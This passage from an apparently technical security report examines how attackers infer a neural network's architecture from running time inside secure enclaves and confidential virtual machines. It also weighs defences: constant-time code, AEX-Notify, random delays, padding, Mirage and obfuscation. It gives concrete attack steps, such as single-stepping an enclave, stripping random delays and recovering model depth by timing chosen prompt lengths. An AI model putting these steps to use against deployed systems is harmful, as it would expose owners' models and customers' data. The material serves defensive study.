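Some attacks, such as WireTap and Battering RAM (described earlier), break the isolation itself and let an attacker read the weights directly. TEE.fail, another physical attack from 2025, extracted attestation keys from servers with newer DDR5 memory. An attacker with such a key could sign a false attestation and receive the decryption key for the weights from a broker. Other failures need no physical access. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw in how TDX moves a running virtual machine between servers. A hostile host at the destination could switch the virtual machine into debug mode and gain complete access to its memory, even after its owner had attested it. Wilke's doctoral dissertation describes how software on the host could forge attestation reports for AMD's SEV-SNP. A check at start-up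 prevents this attack on SGX and TDX.

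## Why isolation does not hide running time, and what the defences cost

None of the timing attacks described so far breaks the isolation of an enclave or a confidential virtual machine. Isolation protects the contents of memory, and an observer can measure running time without reading any memory. The argument has five steps:

1. An enclave controls which software can read and change its memory.
2. A model is useful only if its answers leave the enclave. Whoever sends a question and receives the answer can measure the time in between.
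3. The host also decides when the enclave runs, so it can measure how long the computation takes without seeing the answer.
4. On the same hardware, some architectures take longer than others.
5. The time therefore carries information about the architecture, although nobody has read the enclave's memory.

Stronger encryption or stricter attestation would affect only the first step. MLCapsule's proof avoids the conclusion because its idealised enclave has no clock.

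The argument shows that isolation alone is not enough, but it does not rule out other defences. Step 4 describes how developers normally write software, and they can change this by making different architectures take the same time to run. The argument also does not establish how much the running time reveals, which depends on how many plausible architectures have similar running times. The argument does not matter to an owner whose architecture is already public.

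The right defence depends on who is observing the enclave. A caller can time only the arrival of answers, so equalising those times is enough against a caller. The host can also interrupt the enclave and watch which memory pages it uses, so it may still be able to distinguish two networks with the same total running time.

### Constant-time code

Cryptographers have dealt with timing channels for decades, mainly by writing constant-time code. Under the three rules in Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations*, the code's running time, sequence of instructions and sequence of memory addresses must not depend on secret values. The last two rules also protect against a host or co-resident program that watches the enclave's memory accesses.

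One of Intel's examples is a password check that stops at the first wrong letter. If the password is "oops", a guess that begins with "o" takes slightly longer than one that begins with "a". An attacker can therefore find the letters one at a time, in at most 4 × 26 = 104 guesses instead of 26⁴ = 456,976. A constant-time check always compares every letter.

Memory addresses can also leak secrets. AES encryption uses a 256-byte table that covers four cache lines on most processors. An attacker who can see which line the software reads learns two bits of the secret position in the table. Reading the whole table for every lookup prevents this.

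Constant-time code can add substantial work. RSA software, for example, raises a number to a secret power. The simplest method takes an average of 1.5 multiplications per bit of the key, while Intel's simplest constant-time version always takes three. Intel also warns that a compiler may undo the protection when optimising the program for speed, so developers have to check the compiled code.

These rules suit a neural network's weights because ordinary matrix multiplication already performs the same steps whatever the weights are. Developers would mainly have to rewrite activation functions and other code with branches. That would stop the attack by Spielman and colleagues, but not leaks from hardware that runs faster with certain values.

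The rules do not hide the architecture, because developers normally treat sizes as public when they write constant-time code. The improved password check still takes longer for longer passwords, and Intel leaves it to the calling program to pad them to equal length. Similarly, a larger layer needs more multiplications even after the developer has removed the branches. Constant-time code may even help someone measure the architecture, because it removes variation between inputs that would otherwise make the timings noisier.

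Park and colleagues also say that removing secret-dependent branches does little against their attack, DNN Latency Sequencing, because it recognises long series of instruction times and does not rely on particular branches.

### Data-oblivious training

A program is data-oblivious if any two inputs of the same length produce memory accesses that an observer cannot tell apart. Oblivious RAM is a general but slow way to achieve this. It adds extra reads and writes and regularly reshuffles the data, so an observer learns only how many accesses the program made.

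*TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method for training networks with very wide layers inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. Some of these networks have hundreds of thousands of output units. The software saves time by working with only a small group of units for each training example, chosen with a kind of hash table. The choice depends on the data, so a host that sees which units the software reads can learn something about the example.

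TENNOR reorganises the lookups so that they no longer reveal this. It ran 13 to 470 times faster than a version based on oblivious RAM, and it cut one training run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes.

TENNOR's protection covers values but leaves sizes exposed. Qu and colleagues allow memory accesses to depend on the input length and on fixed parameters, which would include layer widths. They also treat timing attacks as out of scope. A host could therefore still learn the architecture of a network that TENNOR trains. Hiding the sizes as well would require the same operations for every architecture, so a small network would take as much work as a large one.

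### AEX-Notify

AEX-Notify is Intel's defence against single-stepping. It addresses only the host. AEX stands for "asynchronous enclave exit", the exit that an interrupt forces.

Constable and colleagues, who designed AEX-Notify, first worked out why single-stepping is so reliable. Many instructions take only a few cycles, while the arrival time of a timer interrupt has a standard deviation of about 73 cycles, so hitting one particular instruction should be mostly luck. The host improves its chances by clearing a marker in the page tables that records whether the enclave has used a page. The processor must set the marker again during the enclave's next instruction, which lengthens the page lookup from 27 cycles to about 666. The interrupt almost always arrives during that instruction.

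AEX-Notify makes the instruction short again:

1. After an interrupt, the processor resumes the enclave in a trusted piece of code called a handler, not at the point where the program stopped.
2. The handler decodes the program's next instruction to find out which memory pages it needs.
3. It accesses those pages, so that the processor sets the markers and has the addresses and data ready.
4. Half the time, at random, it waits for another 20 cycles.
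5. The program continues, and its next instruction finishes quickly.

In tests on one processor, the host hit the intended instruction about 4% of the time, or 22% at best when it also disturbed the caches. At 22%, the host would need 3.8 million attempts on average to hit ten instructions in a row, and it would not know which attempt had worked.

The defence adds little overhead. It increases the time to resume an enclave from 6,500 to 10,300 cycles. If the operating system interrupts the enclave once every million cycles, the extra time slows the program by less than 0.4%.

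A random delay alone would not have been enough. Constable and colleagues point out that the host could set its timer so early that most interrupts arrived before the enclave had done anything. It could then discard these, as it already does when single-stepping, and keep the few that arrived after exactly one instruction, which would make the attack slower but no less accurate.

Dutly and colleagues defeated part of AEX-Notify by running their own code on the same processor core as the enclave. AEX-Notify's handler competes with this code for the core's resources, so the attackers could tell from the slowdown whether an interrupt had landed in the handler or in the program. They needed eight hours and about 3.5 million interrupts to recover a six-letter secret. Without AEX-Notify, the same attack takes 73 interrupts and less than a second. Turning off hyperthreading, which lets two threads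 share a core, would make the attack harder but would slow the whole machine. Attestation can confirm that hyperthreading is off.

This method probably would not restore the published DNN Latency Sequencing attack, which needs a time for each instruction. A host might still be able to count how often a network repeats its loops, since the counts are the same in every run and the host can average its measurements. A single run would take about nine hours at the pace of the six-letter attack, assuming four million interrupts, or one for each timing in an average Darknet trace. Nobody appears to have tried this on a neural network.

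AEX-Notify does not change the total running time enough to hide anything. Constable and colleagues also exclude page accesses from its scope, so the host can still time the model's layers separately if their code is on different pages.

Developers also have to choose to use AEX-Notify, which requires a processor that supports it and a handler inside the enclave. According to Phoronix's *Intel SGX Async Exit Notification "AEX Notify" Lands In Linux 6.2*, some older processors may gain support through a microcode update. Intel's SGX development kit has included a handler since version 2.22, but Park and colleagues list seven other popular frameworks, including Gramine, Open Enclave and Occlum, that did not yet support AEX-Notify when they wrote their paper. Writing a handler takes expert knowledge of SGX. A model's owner can check through attestation that an enclave has AEX-Notify switched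 on.

### Random delays

A provider could try to hide the running time by adding a random delay to each answer, which works against a caller who asks only once. Duddu and colleagues reported times of 495 milliseconds for the reduced VGG16 and 551 milliseconds for the reduced VGG19. If the delay has a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, a caller can't reliably tell these two networks apart from one answer.

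If the provider adds random delays with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, a caller who averages 100 answers reduces the standard error to 50 / √100 = 5 milliseconds. The 56-millisecond difference between the networks is then easy to see. To keep the standard error at 50 milliseconds, the provider would need delays with a standard deviation of half a second, or about 1.6 seconds if the caller could make 1,000 queries, the example limit in MLCapsule.

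Some delays are even easier to remove. Suppose the provider picks each delay uniformly at random between 0 and 173 milliseconds, which also gives a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. If the caller keeps only the fastest of 100 answers, the delay left in it will average only 173 / 101 ≈ 1.7 milliseconds.

The provider could instead add the same secret delay to every answer, so that averaging would not remove it. This would make it harder to estimate the depth of an image classifier from its total running time. It would not stop NightVision, the method of Ellis and colleagues, because NightVision cancels out any constant delay.

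Duddu and colleagues also suggest corrupting the examples the attacker uses to learn how running time relates to network depth. It is hard to see how a provider could do this, because the attacker collects those examples by timing known networks on their own hardware.

### Padding to a fixed time

Padding is more dependable than random delay. With padding, the provider holds each answer until a fixed time has passed, so a fast neural network appears to take as long as a slow one.

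Duddu and colleagues published timings for six networks, which range from 0.495 to 1.112 seconds, with a mean of 0.730. If every answer takes 1.112 seconds, a caller learns nothing from the timing about which of the six networks is running, but the mean rises by 52%. Allowing two or three different times adds less delay. The table shows the choice with the lowest mean time in each case, assuming that all six networks receive the same number of queries.

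| Allowed times (s) | Most that one answer's time can reveal | Increase in mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.112 | nothing | 52% |
| 0.597 and 1.112 | 1 bit | 17% |
| 0.597, 0.863 and 1.112 | 1.58 bits | 6% |
| All six original times | 2.58 bits | 0% |

With k allowed times, an answer's timing reveals at most log₂ k bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In the second row, the caller can tell whether the network is among the three faster ones or the three slower ones. Repeating the query reveals nothing more, as long as each network always keeps to its allowed time.

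In practice, the provider would have to set the limit above 0.597 seconds. That figure is the standard VGG16's published average over 20 runs, so many runs would take longer. A caller who received a late answer would learn that the network's running time was close to the limit.

The slowdown also varies widely around the mean. With a single allowed time, the slowest network is not delayed at all, while the fastest takes 125% longer. A company that runs only one model faces that model's slowdown, not the mean. It must also choose the limit without reference to its model's true running time. If it set the limit at double that time, a caller who knew the rule could halve the limit to recover the true time.

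Padding is especially unattractive when a company wants to keep an architecture secret because it is unusually fast. Customers would lose that speed if the company delayed every answer to match the time an ordinary model takes.

### Padding a language model

An image classifier usually takes inputs of one size, but the caller of a language model chooses the length of the prompt. This choice can defeat a padding scheme that looks safe for any single answer.

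Take the invented model used earlier to explain NightVision, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Suppose the provider rounds every response time up to a whole second. The caller tries different prompt lengths and finds that the response time jumps from one second to two at about 18,500 tokens, and from two seconds to three at about 26,900. The true time must have grown by one second between those two lengths. The depth is therefore

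L ≈ 1 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × (26,900² − 18,500²) × 4,096) ≈ 32.

The caller could halve the range with each attempt and find both lengths to the nearest 100 tokens in fewer than 20 prompts, or more if the timings are noisy. Rounding limits only what one answer reveals, so the caller can learn more by sending a series of carefully chosen prompts.

To prevent this, the provider needs a target time for every prompt length, and the targets must not depend on its own model. For example, it could imitate a 64-layer model of the same width. By the same formula, this would add about 0.7 seconds to a 16,000-token prompt and 2.7 seconds to a 32,000-token one. It would also roughly double the gaps between output tokens, since a deeper model generates each token more slowly.

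### Mirage: hiding prompts, not architecture

*Mirage* shows that delays can protect a different secret well, the text of other customers' prompts. If a service reuses stored results for prompts that begin the same way, an attacker who knows how someone's prompt begins can guess the next words and check whether the answer starts sooner than usual.

Mirage keeps reusing the stored results but controls when the answer leaves the service:

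1. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening.
2. The first passes at normal speed. By default, a second one soon afterwards triggers the delay.
3. From recent requests that could not reuse any results, Mirage estimates how long a prompt of this length normally takes. It holds the first token until a time that about 97% of such requests would meet.
4. It delays all later tokens by the same amount, so that they do not arrive in a burst.

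Correct guesses and about 97% of wrong ones now produce the same response time. Delaying answers only to the average time would slow responses less, but an attacker could still tell correct guesses from wrong ones by repeating them, because many wrong guesses would take longer than the average and correct guesses hardly ever would. In tests on three families of models, Mirage reduced the success of three published attacks to nearly the level of random guessing.

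The selective delay limits the slowdown. Reusing results can reduce the time to first token by up to 73%, and delaying every answer would lose that gain. Refusing to share results between customers also slows responses, increasing ordinary users' median time to first token by about 45% in tests with a 14-billion-parameter model.

None of this hides the model's architecture. Mirage calculates its target from the model's own response times, so a deeper model gets a later target. It also preserves the gaps between tokens by design. A caller could still measure both the target and the gaps.

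Limiting suspicious queries also protects an architecture less than it protects a prompt. *Mirage* proves that an attacker needs at least about H / C queries, where H is the uncertainty about the secret in bits and C is the most bits that one query can reveal. An unknown eight-digit patient number has about 27 bits of uncertainty, so an attacker who learns one bit per query needs at least 27 queries. If a model is known to have between 28 and 48 layers, its depth has only 4.4 bits of uncertainty, and one precise timing can reveal several bits.

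Mirage also does not defend against privileged attackers or hardware side channels. It works where answers leave the service, so it would not protect against a hostile host.

### Padding that the host cannot recognise

Hiding the running time from the host is much harder, because the host can observe what the enclave does while the caller waits. If the enclave stops and asks the operating system to wake it later, that request reveals exactly when the real work ended. Without a trusted clock, the enclave also cannot reliably wait for a fixed time and can only do a fixed amount of work.

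Adding an empty loop would not hide the running time either. The enclave would keep using the same page of code and hardly touch the rest of its memory, so the host could see when the loop began and subtract the time it took. Even a short delay can be recognised. In one test of their attack on AEX-Notify, Dutly and colleagues correctly identified 98% of the interrupts that landed in the handler's random 20-cycle wait.

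The extra work therefore has to look like part of the network. Duddu and colleagues propose adding dummy computations and layers. They did not test this, and they warn that the delay could be a problem for applications that need quick answers. A dummy layer should call the same functions and use the same amount of memory as a real one. Its output should also feed into the next layer, because otherwise the host might notice from the page accesses that the program never uses the result.

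A developer can add such work without changing the answers. In the blood-test network from the first section, the developer could copy each of the three middle units and halve the weights from each original and its copy to the output. The two halves add up to the old value, so every patient gets the same scores, but the network does twice as many multiplications. This is safer than adding units whose weights are all zero, because some hardware handles zeros faster.

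Depth can grow in a similar way. A ReLU layer outputs only zero or positive values, so adding another ReLU layer that copies its input changes nothing. The added layer would contain many zeros, however, so it might stand out on hardware of that kind.

If a provider padded all its networks to the same number, type and size of layers, even a host that could run the enclave one instruction at a time would see only the shape they share. This applies the principle of constant-time code to the network's architecture. The defence would need hardware whose speed does not depend on the weights, and every network would have to do as much computation as the largest.

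Based on MLCapsule's measurements, making MobileNet take as long as VGG-16 in the enclave would multiply its running time by about 2.7. A shape large enough to contain both networks could take even longer.

### Disguising the architecture

Obfuscation adds less overhead than giving every network the same shape. The developer changes one network's architecture so that an attacker recovers a misleading version. One tool, NeurObfuscator, converts a network into another that computes the same function with a different architecture.

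Park and colleagues are sceptical of this approach because the converted network is often still accurate, so an attacker who recovers its architecture has a useful design. They also note that the existing tools were not made for enclaves or single-stepping. ModelObfuscator, for example, is meant to stop people from reverse-engineering the software, and NNReArch requires special hardware.

The first objection to obfuscation is strongest when the attacker only wants a design that works. If the original was valuable because it was small and fast, an obfuscated version full of unnecessary operations is worth less to a competitor. But the owner has to run that slower version too, and a skilled attacker might recognise and remove the unnecessary operations. Unlike padding to a common shape, obfuscation sets no limit on what the attacker can learn.

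Obfuscation may give even less protection against evasion, where the attacker needs only a similar network. Park and colleagues recovered a partly wrong architecture for LeNet, and it was still good enough for evasion. They did not test a deliberately disguised network, so it is unclear how different from the real architecture the disguise would have to be to prevent evasion.
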